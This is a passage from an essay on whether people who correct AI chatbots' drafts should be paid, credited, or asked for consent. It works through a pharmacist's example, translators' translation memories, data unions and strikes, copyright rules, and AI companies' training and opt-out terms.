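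A startup called Yupp tried paying people to compare answers from different AI models, choose the better one and say why. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, each round of feedback usually earned between 0 and 250 credits, or up to 25 cents at 1,000 credits to the dollar. Each prompt also cost credits. Users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month.

Yupp signed up 1.3 million users and sold data to several AI labs, YesPress reports, but it announced its closure in March 2026. AI Directory's *yupp ai shuts down less than year after launch* quotes Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, as blaming a lack of "product market fit". YesPress adds that the labs now wanted data from experts and systems that carry out tasks more than ratings of chatbot answers. Yupp therefore had little trouble finding people to rate answers for small payments, but it couldn't find enough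 buyers for the data. This suggests that rating chatbot answers is unlikely to provide a living, but it is little evidence about the price of a pharmacist's corrections, which are closer to what the labs wanted.

Under a *data dividend*, a company, or a government using taxes on companies, would put money into a pool and divide it equally among users, so nobody would have to price each correction. If a company with 500 million users set aside $1 billion a year, each would receive $2. But a pharmacist who corrected a hundred doses would get the same $2 as someone who never corrected anything.

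Jonker considers a similar idea, a basic income that the state would pay to everyone in recognition of their data. He grants that this would avoid having to decide who contributed what. But the profits taxed to fund it rise and fall, companies can change their accounts to avoid the tax, and users would have no more say over the terms than before. Benn and Lazar also note that technology companies are very good at avoiding taxes. In the closest example in Li and colleagues' paper, Shutterstock planned to sell AI-generated images and announced that it would compensate artists, though the details were unclear when Li and colleagues wrote.

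### Unions and strikes

A *data union* would negotiate with a company on behalf of many users. *Data Unions*, an article in the *California Law Review*, compares its case for them with the early twentieth-century campaign for "industrial democracy", which sought to give workers more control over their conditions. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes them as a check on powerful AI companies. Besides money, a union could ask for other things, such as for a company to publish how often its model makes mistakes about medicines.

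Data unions have hardly been tested in practice. Jonker mentions one in the Netherlands, founded by 2018, but describes no agreement it has won. The progress.org wiki's machine-written entry *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2026) finds no large working precedent. It also reports that the economist David Levine replied "If only" to *Radical Markets*, in which Posner and Weyl imagine a union threatening Facebook or Google with a strike and say the technical details would be complex.

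In a *data strike*, users withhold their data until a company changes its terms. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a recommender system, which picks films or other items for each user, according to the progress.org entry. When about 30% of users took part, the system lost roughly half the benefit of personalisation. Strikes became less effective as the dataset grew, because the remaining users' data could make up for what was missing. The largest AI companies would therefore be the hardest to pressure. The simulation measured the quality of recommendations, and a model's knowledge of medicines might not decline in the same way.

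Collective action has sometimes worked. Li and colleagues describe how Reddit's volunteer moderators negotiated together for better moderation tools, and how workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, used a tool called Turkopticon to improve their conditions. The moderators knew one another and could see what they were contributing, which is rarely true of people who correct chatbots.

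A strike by Copilot users would be easy to join. Strikers usually give up their pay and boycotters give up a product, but these users could switch off training and carry on working. A company facing a large strike could remove the switch or charge for it, and would still have the old corrections and the models already trained on them. Jonker therefore thinks that strikers need a right to have their data deleted, with rules to stop companies from using models built on it. Some employers already have much of what a union might ask for, since companies such as OpenAI don't train on business accounts by default.

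Users could also put pressure on a company by deliberately supplying bad data, or by giving their data to a competitor. Pharmacists couldn't justify supplying bad data, because patients might take the wrong doses. Giving data to a competitor is more attractive, and a professional body could organise it by collecting members' corrections and offering them to whichever developer agreed to its terms. Members would first have to check that their employers allowed it and that it wouldn't breach patients' privacy.

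Following the philosopher Allen Wood, Susser distinguishes two kinds of remedy. A government can *interfere*, for example by banning unpaid training on corrections, or it can strengthen the weaker side, for example by protecting data unions. A ban would stop the practice at once, but if companies responded by ending free accounts, some users would be worse off. Stronger bargaining rights carry less risk of this, because users who like the present arrangement could keep it.

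### Whether leisure becomes work

Lanier and Weyl write that "we now work all day, every day". Their examples include tagging an old friend in a birthday photograph and asking Alexa to skip a song. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the whole idea. If skipping a song is work, then so is asking a chatbot for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and there is hardly any leisure left.

Jonker can accept most of this objection. He agrees that such activities don't feel like work, and proposes only that the law should treat similar imbalances of power similarly. Kim and Vincent also concede something by calling the labour "thin", though a critic could reply that thin labour might deserve only low pay. The objection is also much weaker for corrections that people make on the job. The pharmacist was already at work when she fixed the leaflet, so calling her edit work takes nothing away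 from her free time.

A more practical worry is that payment would change how people behave when they aren't working. Li and colleagues cite a study in which contributors to Wikidata, a free public database, said they would be less motivated if others used their contributions mainly for profit. Someone who now explains a mistake out of kindness might be less willing to do it for half a cent. Paid work also brings supervision, and many people would rather go unpaid than be supervised. Lanier and Weyl expect data unions to certify the quality of members' data, so someone would check the corrections and reject some of them.

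### Whether the payments would be trivial

The economic objection is that the payments would be too small to bother with. The progress.org entry describes a model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar in which users' data overlaps, so once one user has shared, the platform can get another's data for almost nothing. Something similar can happen with corrections. Suppose a company would pay $100 to learn the right dose of a medicine, and two pharmacists know it. The company needs only one of them, so each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls towards zero. If they bargain together, they can hold out for most of the $100.

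So a low individual price doesn't show that the group contributes little, which is one of the main arguments for a union. But a union can't make a small total large. In the example of a million corrections that together add $1 million to a model's value, a union that won the entire gain would have only $1 per correction to distribute. Posner and Weyl suggest that extra data may become more valuable as models grow more capable, but Levine noted that they say only that this "may actually" be so, and thought that too weak a basis for a radical proposal.

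*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related argument that the more AI is designed to automate human tasks, the more it depends on data from humans. Even if this is true, it may not help most of the people who correct chatbots. When Yupp closed, its customers still wanted human data, but from experts.

Li and colleagues accept that payment won't always be feasible or desirable, and suggest that people might instead seek a say in how companies use automation. Kim and Vincent expect data unions, strikes and rights over data to give users only "modest forms of bargaining power". For most people who ask for a shorter email or a different recipe, a say in the terms is probably worth more than the money. Payment makes most sense for the explanation the pharmacist types after her leaflet is finished, because writing it takes extra time and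 companies already pay experts for similar work.

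## The view that correctors should be credited

Suppose the pharmacist finishes her leaflet and then types out why patients take this medicine only once a day. She wants no money for this, because she is glad to help other people's patients. A year later the company advertises a model with expert knowledge of medicines and praises its engineers without mentioning pharmacists. It would be odd for her to ask for wages now, but she could fairly object that the company is presenting pharmacists' knowledge as its own achievement.

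Her objection might be about authorship, since she wrote the explanation and people normally put their names on what they write. It might be about professional standing, because pharmacists win jobs and promotions partly by showing what they have done, and nobody can see what she did here. Or it might be about honesty, because a hospital choosing an assistant has good reason to ask whether the assistant's knowledge of doses came from pharmacists or from strangers on the internet, even if she would rather not be mentioned.

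Money doesn't settle any of these complaints, because payment and credit are separate. A ghostwriter takes the fee and gives up the credit, while a mathematician who finds a gap in a colleague's proof usually gets a line of thanks and no fee. Textbook authors often thank readers who spotted mistakes, and software companies often name the researchers who report security flaws, but someone who tells a newspaper that it printed the wrong date rarely expects a mention. The difference seems to be how much skill it took to find the mistake. If so, the pharmacist's correction of the dose is more like reporting a security flaw, and most requests for a shorter email are more like pointing out the wrong date.

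### Translators and their memories

Professional translators have faced this question for much longer than chatbot users. In the 1980s some were already correcting machine translations of weather reports and public health documents.

Since the early 1990s many translators have also used a *translation memory*, a database that stores each sentence of a text next to its translation. Suppose a translator has worked on a washing-machine manual containing "Close the door before starting the cycle," and the next manual has "Close the lid before starting the cycle." Six of the seven words match, so the software offers her the old translation and she edits it as needed. This saves her time, but it gives the agency that hired her a reason to pay less. If her normal rate is 10 cents a word and the agency pays 60% of that for near matches, the sentence earns her 42 cents instead of 70. *Translation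 Resources and Translator Disempowerment*, by Moorkens, Lewis and colleagues, describes such discounts as common.

Machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with good translations, and translators had been storing such pairs in translation memories for years. According to Moorkens and colleagues, these memories became the main source of training text for the statistical systems of the time. One company later held more than 8.7 billion pairs covering 222 languages, a figure that Moorkens and Lewis (2019) quote in *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data*.

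In *post-editing*, the machine translates first and the translator corrects the result. The record then holds the original sentence, the machine's attempt and the corrected version, like the pharmacist's log of her request, the draft and the leaflet she printed. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, describes post-editing as a continuous supply of high-quality training data. Agencies pay translators for this work, as the pharmacy pays the pharmacist, though often at a reduced rate. But they are paying for the finished text, and translators get almost no extra pay and no acknowledgement for helping to train the next system.

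### How translators lose their rights and their names

Translators often start with a strong legal claim. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a translation can be a protected work in its own right, although anyone who publishes it also needs permission from the author of the original. CEATL, a European council of literary translators' associations, explains in *International conventions and recommendations* that the translator is the author of one particular translation, as distinct from the other possible translations of the same text. In France and Germany, someone who builds a translation memory may also own rights in the database.

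These rights seldom stay with the translator. Yamada writes that most agencies' contracts assign the memory to the agency or its client. Where the contract doesn't mention the memory, translators usually hand it over anyway, because that is the custom. Moorkens and colleagues cite surveys in which around 80% of translators work freelance, and a freelancer who withheld the file could lose the agency's goodwill or have trouble getting paid. As far as Moorkens and colleagues knew, nobody had ever tested the ownership of translation data in court.

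The standard file formats for exchanging translation memories can record who translated each sentence, but agencies typically remove this information. Training then breaks the text into words and parts of words, and Moorkens and Lewis conclude that nobody can trace an individual translator's contribution after that. They also point out that if the names are kept, a leak could break European privacy law.

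Translators have not pressed hard for anyone to keep track of their names. Moorkens and colleagues explain that many seem to have accepted shared translation memories as a fair exchange, because translators benefit from each other's old sentences, usually in the same field. Training a machine on the memory changes the exchange, because the machine can then translate in unrelated fields, sometimes for clients who hire no translator. So the lack of complaint about memories doesn't show that translators are content to go unmentioned now.

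### Owning the data together

Moorkens and Lewis doubt that individual royalties would work, since nobody can tell how much each translator contributed. They suggest that translators own the data jointly, as a *digital commons*. They take a list of seven rights from Charlotte Hess and the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Members could have the right to view the data, add to it, extract from it, change or remove their own contributions, help to manage it, decide who holds which rights, and sell or lease access. A new member might have only the first few rights, and an elected committee might decide which companies could train on the data.

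The commons couldn't compete with large companies at building translation systems. Moorkens and Lewis hope it could grow large and good enough for those companies to pay for access, and the royalties would go to the translators' community. It would also keep a central store of attributed, quality-checked translations, so translators could regain some credit as well as income.

They admit it is less clear how to start one. Translators or donors would have to cover the early costs. Freelancers are scattered around the world, and some believe that agreeing on prices would break competition law. The obvious organiser is the International Federation of Translators, whose member organisations represent about 80,000 people, but it doesn't cover every country. The existing large shared pools belong to the buyers.

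Pharmacists would find this easier in one way, because a commons could use their licences to check who its members were. But translators often keep copies of their own translation memories, whereas only the AI company has a complete log of the pharmacist's corrections. She would have to save each draft and correction herself, or persuade the company to give her a copy of the log.

### Yamada's account of invisible teachers

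Yamada cites a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in which more than a third of British literary translators had lost work to generative AI and more than 40% had seen their income fall. But Yamada thinks translators' deeper fear, beyond unemployment, is that people will stop seeing translation as creative judgement and start seeing it as replaceable data processing. Higher pay alone would not remove that fear.

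Yamada calls what happened to translators *invisible teacherisation*. By building translation memories, post-editing and checking quality, they taught machines to translate, and nobody recognised them as teachers. A critic could reply that teachers mean to teach, while these translators only meant to deliver a translation. This objection is fair against a claim for teachers' wages but weaker against a claim for credit, because an honest account of how the machines learned would mention translators whatever they had intended. It would also have to avoid exaggerating their part, since Yamada accepts that large language models learn mainly from ordinary text in one language.

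Yamada's other concept is *appropriation without consumption*, which means taking value from a work without anyone reading, watching or listening to it. Copyright law and the habits of giving credit both developed around copies that people read. A translator's name goes on the title page because readers will see it there. A company that only extracts statistical patterns from a translation produces no copy for a reader, so there is no obvious place to put the translator's name.

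Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act makes this kind of use largely legal. It lets people use a work without permission if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, if they use no more than they need, and if they don't unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. So a company in Japan generally doesn't need permission to analyse somebody's translation of a novel to train a model, though it would need permission to publish the translation.

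Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs illustrates the condition about unreasonable harm with the example of a developer who trains on large amounts of one creator's work and ends up with a model that imitates the creator's style. Yamada doubts that many translators could use this condition. Only the rights holder can sue, and most commercial translators have signed their rights away. Translators would also have to prove that the training data included their translations, and nobody has settled how much imitation is too much.

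The European Union lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining and requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use. Japan requires neither an opt-out nor a summary, and Yamada calls its law "especially extractive" by comparison. This seems right about a translator's legal options, but an opt-out keeps a translation out of training and does not credit the translator. Only the summary concerns credit, since it could at least reveal that translators had contributed.

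Yamada's remedies have a similar emphasis. Yamada proposes contracts that cover AI training, societies that collect and share out revenue as music royalty societies do, machine-readable opt-outs, and a reform of Article 30-4. These concern money, permission or disclosure, and none would credit a translator by name. The disclosure duty that Yamada wants in the reformed law comes closest, but it would credit translators as a group.

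### Whether an edit can be a protected work

Translators at least tend to have a copyright to sign away. The pharmacist has one only if her edit is original enough.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that with current technology a prompt doesn't make the user the author of the output, even if the user revises the prompt many times. The Authors Guild had compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel. According to Jones Day's summary of the report, *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025), picking the best of several outputs isn't a creative act. So rating or regenerating an answer gives the user no copyright in it.

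Copyright may cover a person's edits and other additions to AI-generated material, but not the underlying material, and the Copyright Office decides case by case, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025). In 2023 the Office accepted *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with human-written text and images made by the AI service Midjourney, but held that copyright did not protect the individual images.

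Jason Allen's dispute with the Office is closer to the case of an edited draft. Allen generated a picture with Midjourney, altered it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software and applied to register the whole work. The Office agreed that he had added some creative work of his own, but refused registration when he declined to exclude the part that Midjourney had made. In its *Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office told the court that it would have registered Allen's own contributions if he had agreed to exclude the rest, and that it had registered thousands of works made with AI. The case was still open in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

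In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who had named a machine as the author of a picture. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that this leaves the rule against machine authors in place but doesn't settle how much a human has to contribute to count as an author.

The pharmacist's change from "twice" to "once" falls far short of the threshold. American copyright excludes ideas and discoveries, so nobody can own the fact that patients take this medicine once a day. Her wording isn't original either, because any pharmacist correcting this leaflet would write "once", whereas translators given the same page would all translate it differently. Her training doesn't make the correction original, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone isn't enough.

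A single factual correction can therefore qualify for copyright only through its wording. If the pharmacist writes a paragraph explaining the dose, copyright may protect her sentences, but anyone can repeat the fact in other words. Copyright might also protect a new, warmer greeting she writes for the leaflet, even though the greeting is much less important than the dose. Even then, her employer would normally own the copyright, because she wrote the leaflet as part of her job.

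In *Literary Post-editing and the Question of Copyright*, Taivalkoski-Shilov and Koponen (2024) say that post-editors, who correct machine translations, can earn copyright in a literary text if they change enough and the result is sufficiently original. Their study covered two published books made this way. The two post-editors approached the job differently and differed in how far they saw the final text as their own.

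In many countries authors have *moral rights*, including the right to be named, as well as economic ones. Under the Berne Convention they can claim authorship even after selling the economic rights, so a translator who has signed away the royalties may still be entitled to credit. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) argues that the EU's data-mining exceptions deal only with economic rights and leave moral rights to national law, so a developer who trains AI legally could still be liable in a country such as France for failing to name the authors. The argument is untested, and it would apply only to people who have created a work, so it could help a literary translator but not the pharmacist who changed one word.

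This is a weak reason to deny the pharmacist credit. Scientists can't copyright their discoveries, but other scientists routinely credit them. Her claim to credit is based on standing and honesty, which copyright law was not designed to protect.

### What creative workers said about credit

It is less clear how many people want credit for training a model. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers about consent, credit and compensation. Only some wanted credit, while almost all wanted companies to ask before training on their work. All 20 wanted compensation, though many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed in the job.

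Some of those who didn't want credit thought they weren't famous enough for anyone to care. "I don't think anyone would know who I am anyway," one writer said. Others thought the credit belonged to their employer. A third group didn't want their names attached to things they couldn't control. One designer would have been furious if someone on the far right had made images with a model trained on his work. His objection was to the use itself, but being credited would have made it worse. Another participant mentioned the inventor of Keurig coffee machines, who came to regret how much waste they produced.

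The interviews give little support to the idea that people care more about recognition than about money. Kyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which creative workers gave up some pay for credit, but that credit appeared with their work, where an audience or an employer might notice it. A name on a list of people whose work trained a model may do much less for a career.

Some of this probably applies to people who only correct. Participants cared less about work they did for an employer than about their personal projects, and correcting a machine's draft at work is likely to mean even less to them. If a professional writer doubts that anyone would recognise her name, someone who fixed one sentence has even more reason to doubt that anyone would recognise theirs. The programmers' views may be the most relevant, since all seven were employees and programmers often edit AI-written code.

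Unlike most of these people, the pharmacist has a licence and a professional reputation that follow her from job to job. She might want credit for that reason, but she has a stronger reason to avoid blame. If a patient takes the wrong dose after reading an AI-written leaflet, she won't want the family to find her name in the model's credits.

These are guesses, and the study can't show how common any attitude is. Kyi and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr. The participants' average age was under 29, and they were discussing their own creative works. People who are late in their careers or who correct AI systems all day might feel differently about credit.

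### Forms of acknowledgement

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether academic citation can cope with thousands of hidden contributors, or whether researchers should just cite the AI model. Researchers could cite the exact version of the model, and the model's developer could describe the contributors in that version's documentation. The company would then have to decide whether to name people, name professions or only describe the data.

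A public list of names is the most personal kind of credit. It suits a small project in which 50 pharmacists agree to check answers about medicines, but ordinary users are much harder to list. As described earlier, companies such as Anthropic detach chats from users' accounts before training, so they would have to keep some link between the two to name the correctors. Naming correctors could also expose patients. If a list names the only specialist in a rare disease at a small hospital, and the training data includes her leaflets, someone might work out who her patients are. Moorkens and Lewis think a trusted third party could record translators' wishes without exposing them, and a similar body could hold the names of correctors.

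A list can also credit people whose corrections had no effect on the model. The company may have filtered out the pharmacist's correction, or used it in a model that it never released. Even if the correction reached the final model, it is hard to tell whether it changed anything, as a later section discusses. The company could truthfully thank her for submitting corrections, but it couldn't say that the model gives the right dose because of her. If being listed brought prestige, it would also encourage some people to submit unnecessary corrections.

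Crediting a profession avoids most of the privacy problem. A company could say that corrections from pharmacists helped improve the model's answers about medicines. This answers Yamada's worry about translators quite well, because the public would learn that the system depends on a skilled profession. But the company would have to know which users were pharmacists, since patients and carers correct doses too. Worse, a patient might take the credit to mean that pharmacists had approved the leaflet, so the company would need to add that no pharmacist had checked it.

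Crediting a profession as a group also prevents individual members from opting out. A pharmacist who thinks the product is dangerous can take her name off a list, but a credit to pharmacists would still include her. French and German law let authors publish anonymously and object to being named as the author of someone else's work. A company could apply the same principle to corrections by naming only people who ask to be named and removing their names from later versions if they change their minds.

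The company could document the dataset without naming anyone. It could state how many corrections it used, which subjects and dates they covered, whether users had opted in, how it filtered the corrections and whether experts checked the result. The hospital choosing an assistant would find this more useful than a list of strangers' names. Moorkens and Lewis complain that people compare data to oil or gold, as if it occurred naturally, and this documentation would also correct that false impression. Forcada (2023), in *Licensing and Usage Rights of Language Data in Machine Translation*, points out that human labour goes into every kind of data that machine translation uses.

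But documentation doesn't help the pharmacist's career. The company could give her a private record of her corrections, with patients' details removed, to share with employers or anyone else she chooses. Providing this record would mean keeping her corrections linked to her account for longer, so the company should do it only if she asks. She could then prove that she had explained the dose correctly without appearing to vouch for every leaflet the model writes.

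## The view that users should decide how their corrections are used

People who hold the fourth view think permission comes before pay and credit. An AI company could pay the pharmacist for her edit and thank her in the model's documentation, and she might still be angry that nobody had asked her. In their view, she can choose to give her correction away for nothing, but a fee doesn't make up for using it without her agreement.

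Suppose a hospital prints a photograph of a patient's rash in a textbook without asking her, then sends her $50. Most people would think she still had a complaint, even if $50 is a generous price. If the hospital had asked and she had agreed, she would have no complaint, even without the money. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) starts from the same medical tradition, in which valid consent must be informed, voluntary, and given by someone capable of deciding. A doctor who treats a patient without consent acts wrongly even if the treatment would have helped. By that standard, a company can't justify using the pharmacist's edit just by promising better models for everyone.

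It isn't clear that corrections deserve so strict a standard. The word "once" reveals nothing about anyone, unlike the photograph, which shows the patient's body. The dose is also in reference books, where anyone can look it up without a pharmacist's permission.

### What a correction can reveal

The better reasons for asking concern the rest of the log. Suppose the pharmacist told the assistant that the leaflet was for a retired vet in her village whose kidneys are failing. Deleting his name wouldn't stop his neighbours from recognising him. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* makes the same point about context, and cites reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

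The company could delete everything about the patient, but then it couldn't tell that the lower dose was only for him. Training safely on a correction sometimes requires its most sensitive details.

Corrections can also expose an employer's secrets. GitHub says it doesn't train on private code that it merely stores, but it may train on whatever Copilot reads of that code while a programmer works on it, unless the programmer opts out. Some employers have reacted, including Washington State University, whose *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using a personal Copilot plan on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval.

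The pharmacist may not mind who sees her professional judgement, but she may object to what it is used for. She might be happy for her corrections to improve a tool that helps pharmacists write leaflets, but not one that replaces pharmacists. Removing names would not address that objection. Almost all the creative workers in Kyi and colleagues' study also wanted companies to ask first.

The pharmacist also can't give permission for everyone involved. The patient's illness is private, and the hospital may have rules about its documents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) both make this the user's responsibility, requiring users to promise that they have all the rights and permissions needed for what they type. Anthropic's users also agree to cover the company's losses from legal claims that arise from their feedback. A pharmacist who rates a leaflet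 as a favour is therefore unpaid and, under these terms, takes on some legal risk.

### What users have agreed to

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on an ordinary user's chat only if the user had opted in or rated the chat, or if the company had flagged it for safety review. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would ask all these users to choose whether to allow training. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms, and after that they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses. The change covers new chats and old ones that a user resumes. Chats that a user deletes won't be used in future training.

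Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, but *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reports that the choice appeared in a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a training switch already set to "On". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, therefore classes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, which seems right. Users who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to five years of storage, and Anthropic can't distinguish them from users who read the pop-up and wanted to help.

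Under a policy that took effect on 24 April 2026, GitHub can train AI on the Copilot output that individual subscribers and free users accept or modify, unless they opt out. Users who had already refused data collection under an earlier setting remained opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* allows the company to share this data with its owner, Microsoft, for training, but a user's opt-out also applies to Microsoft. Opting out stops only future collection, so a programmer who finds the setting in June has to ask GitHub separately to delete what it collected in May.

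*User Privacy and Large Language Models* examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six developers train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is weaker because its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the paper relies on a notice inside the chatbot. Only Anthropic's and Google's documents clearly listed user feedback as training material. Only Microsoft described removing particular personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default.

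Users who refuse can also lose features. Copilot works the same for people who opt out, but Gemini doesn't. Gemini's training control is a setting called "Keep activity", and Google says that turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including Gmail and Google Docs, and prevents it from carrying out tasks in a remote browser. A pharmacist who wants Gemini to read her email therefore has to let Google train on her chats. Storing a chat to provide a service is different from training on it, so Google could offer a separate switch for each, even if there are technical reasons for storing more data when an assistant does more.

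### Ratings after an opt-out

At three of the four main products, switching training off doesn't cover ratings or other feedback:

| Product | Training on individual accounts | Feedback from a user who has opted out | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (terms of January 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | No training by default |
| Claude (terms of October 2025) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Anthropic will train on the conversation | No training by default, but a rating may permit it |
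| Gemini (notice of October 2026) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Separate terms may apply |
| GitHub Copilot (policy of April 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out | GitHub lists ratings among the data it won't use | Excluded |

There is a fair argument for the exception. Nobody has to press the thumbs-down button, and a person who does presumably hopes the company will act on the feedback. But the company can receive more than the person meant to send. If the pharmacist asks Gemini about her own pregnancy in the morning and sends feedback in the afternoon just to report that a leaflet was wrong, Google's notice lets it use both chats, along with any files she uploaded. Google can keep the reviewed material for up to three years.

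The exception also means that if she opts out and then presses thumbs-down, she gives the company permission to train on the entire conversation, even though she has told it less about the error than if she had typed "that's wrong, it's once a day". The typed message is probably just part of the chat, so the opt-out would protect it. Anthropic's terms leave some doubt about this, because they define feedback to include "ideas and suggestions for improvement", though its help pages describe feedback as something users send with the rating buttons.

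OpenAI's terms let it use feedback "without restriction or compensation to you", and Anthropic's let it use feedback "without any obligation or other payment to you". These clauses probably defeat most claims for payment under the contract, though few people read the terms before clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### Business accounts

Companies that buy AI tools for their staff get better privacy terms than individual users do. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* calls this a two-tiered system, in which organisations get privacy automatically while consumers have to ask for it and may not get it.

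Businesses do pay more and have more secrets, as defenders of the present defaults can point out. But individual subscribers also pay, and a self-employed pharmacist owes her patients the same duty of confidence as a hospital pharmacist does. The business terms also make it hard to argue that an assistant has to train on its users' corrections in order to run. A more likely reason for the different defaults is that a provider would notice if a hospital refused to buy the product, but not if an individual did.

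A business account gives control to the hospital rather than the pharmacist, and the hospital can opt in to training without her agreement. If she opened a personal account with her work email address, OpenAI or Anthropic may move it into her employer's account, where an administrator can see what she typed. Anthropic may also train on a business user's chats if that user rates a reply, so a hospital that chose the product for its privacy would need to tell its staff not to rate replies.

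### Objection and erasure in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies when a correction is *personal data*, meaning it relates to someone the company or anyone else could reasonably identify. The word "once" isn't personal data on its own, but it becomes personal data when it appears in a log beside the pharmacist's account name or her patient's illness.

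A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of the options. To consent under the regulation, a person has to take a clear affirmative step, so a switch that the company has already set to "On" doesn't count. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. A company can instead rely on its *legitimate interests*, but it has to show that the interest is lawful, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Google and GitHub both rely on legitimate interests for training in Europe. Google does ask for consent before it trains on recordings of users' voices, which are off by default. So a pharmacist who corrects Gemini aloud has to opt in before Google trains on the recording, but if she types the same correction, Google trains on it unless she opts out.

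People whose data a company uses on this basis have a right to object. They must give reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. If the objection succeeds, they can also have the data erased. Google, in its notice of October 2026, and GitHub, in its 2026 update, both tell European users about the right to object. The opt-out switch is usually easier because it requires no reason, but it mostly affects future corrections, while objection and erasure can cover those already in the log.

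Users may not be able to delete every copy of their corrections. The copies that Google disconnects from users' accounts for its outside reviewers remain even if the user deletes everything, because Google no longer knows whose they are. The regulation largely allows this, since a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to honour that person's request for erasure unless the person supplies enough information to find the right record. Disconnecting a correction from the pharmacist's account therefore protects her privacy but gives her less control over the correction.

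The law is less settled once a company has trained on the data. Pistilli and Trevelin think developers very probably fail to respect withdrawal and deletion, because the influence of a person's data stays in the weights (a later section covers whether it can be removed). In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said that regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully used training data, or even the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both data and algorithms, though *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found no such action against a large developer of language models by 2025. These orders are penalties for breaking the law, and aren't a practical remedy for one pharmacist who has changed her mind.

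### Disclosure laws

Users can't object to a use of their corrections that they don't know about, and two newer laws address this. One, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, developers state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers who don't comply.

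California's Training Data Transparency Act, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and when they collected it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* predicts that the law will have little effect, because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

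Both laws would help the pharmacist learn that a company trains on chats, but not whether it had used her leaflet, and neither gives her a way to refuse. California's general privacy law adds rights to see and delete personal information, but its opt-out covers selling or sharing data, and a company that trains its own model on its own logs is arguably doing neither. These laws may be more useful to journalists and regulators, who can compare the summaries with what the companies tell their users.

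### Shared pools of feedback

So far the pharmacist has decided alone, using a switch whose settings the company chose. Under a collective version of this view, contributors would put their corrections into a shared pool and decide together who could use it. They would hold the data themselves, whereas data unions would bargain over logs that the companies hold.

WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, shows that people will share their chats when asked. In 2023 and 2024, its researchers offered free access to ChatGPT, including a version that OpenAI normally charged for, to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. The terms were unusually clear. The researchers asked permission before the first message, and anyone who disliked the deal could use ChatGPT elsewhere.

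However, WildChat's users gave up control when they agreed. Once a conversation is public, anyone can download it, and nobody can recall the copies. ShareLM, a browser plugin from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, gives users a little more control. It collects their conversations with various chatbots, lets them rate the replies, and gives them time to delete anything private before it joins a public dataset. After that, they can't recall the copies either.

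*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), by Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, criticises the leading AI companies for keeping most human feedback to themselves. To give contributors a continuing reason to take part, it proposes that communities of users give feedback on specialised models, which then improve for those same users. The feedback also goes into a general open pool. Pharmacists, for example, might use a model for leaflets that gets better each month because they correct it. This is again repayment by improvement, but contributors know about it and the improvement goes to the people who made the corrections.

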